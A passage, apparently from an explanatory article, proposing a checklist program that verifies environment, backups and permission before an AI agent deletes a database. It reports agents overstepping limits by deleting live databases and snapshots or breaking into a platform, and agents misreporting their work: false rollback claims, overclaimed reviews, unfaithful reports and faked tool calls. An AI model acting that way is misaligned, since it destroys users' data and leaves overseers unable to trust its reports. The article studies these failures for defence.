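| Tested backup | Whether a copy exists out of the command's reach, and whether a trial restore worked | Whether the company can do without anything the copy lacks |
| Stated permission | Whether the user named this database or confirmed this deletion | Whether a vaguer request covers it |

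The name of a file or folder can mislead anyone judging what it contains. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the invented example of an agent that needs disk space and finds a folder called "active" among the backups. The agent assumes the folder holds backups still in progress, but it holds the only usable restore points. The deletion command is well formed and the agent has permission to run it. Showing a person when the database last used those files would help more than showing the command.

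The program also has to repeat the checks for every target. *Safety Sentry* (2026) describes an agent cleaning up unused email addresses, where checking one address doesn't show that the next is safe to delete.

To check the environment, the program should look at where the command will go, because the agent may be wrong about that. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), small AI models carried out jobs on test databases. On one database system, 23 of the 57 runs that lost data did so because a command meant for staging emptied the live data, which was in the section where every connection starts.

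The backup is the most valuable item, because it limits the damage if the other four answers are wrong. Kaya and colleagues also used scripts to make 22 kinds of mistake on four database systems. Each maker's minimum recommended backup setup restored every tracked row that was lost. But the backup has to be out of the deletion's reach. In February 2026 a coding agent at DataTalks.Club deleted a live database along with its automatic snapshots, and the data came back only because the hosting company had another copy.

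The program should also test the restore instead of relying on what the agent says about it. When an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database in 2025, it told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

Of the five items, permission requires the most judgement. If the user named orders_old, a program can match the name. If the user only mentioned test data, the software should show the user the facts from the other four items and ask whether to delete the database. Asking wouldn't cause much approval fatigue if agents seldom delete databases. An item with no answer, such as a database with no recorded owner, should also block the deletion until someone resolves it.

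Either the environment item or the backup item would have stopped the PocketOS deletion without requiring any judgement. The environment item works only if the records are correct, which is another reason to require the backup.

### Filling in the list without doing the checks

If the agent fills in this list itself, it may report checks it never made, much as surgical teams tick items nobody has performed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this for file reviews. They asked agents running on 12 models to review every file in a collection, then compared each agent's report with a record of what it had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

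Smyth and colleagues found that agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 review runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that made the false claim missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

Agents would probably skip a smaller share of a five-item list, because it is much shorter than these reviews, which Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding. But false reports are also common in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

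Delegating part of the work to other agents doesn't solve this. In a separate experiment by Smyth and colleagues, delegation led to more complete reviews, but when a review was still incomplete, the agent didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases.

It is safer to have a program run the checks and fill in the list. The agent then supplies only the database ID, and a person or a checking agent handles the items that need judgement. The program should also keep its records where the agent can't change them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026. METR found faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

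The program should repeat all five checks just before the deletion, because earlier results can go out of date. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined agents that reported working or verified code when the code had never run in its final form. Some had tested an earlier version. A backup check from that morning has the same problem if someone has since changed the database.
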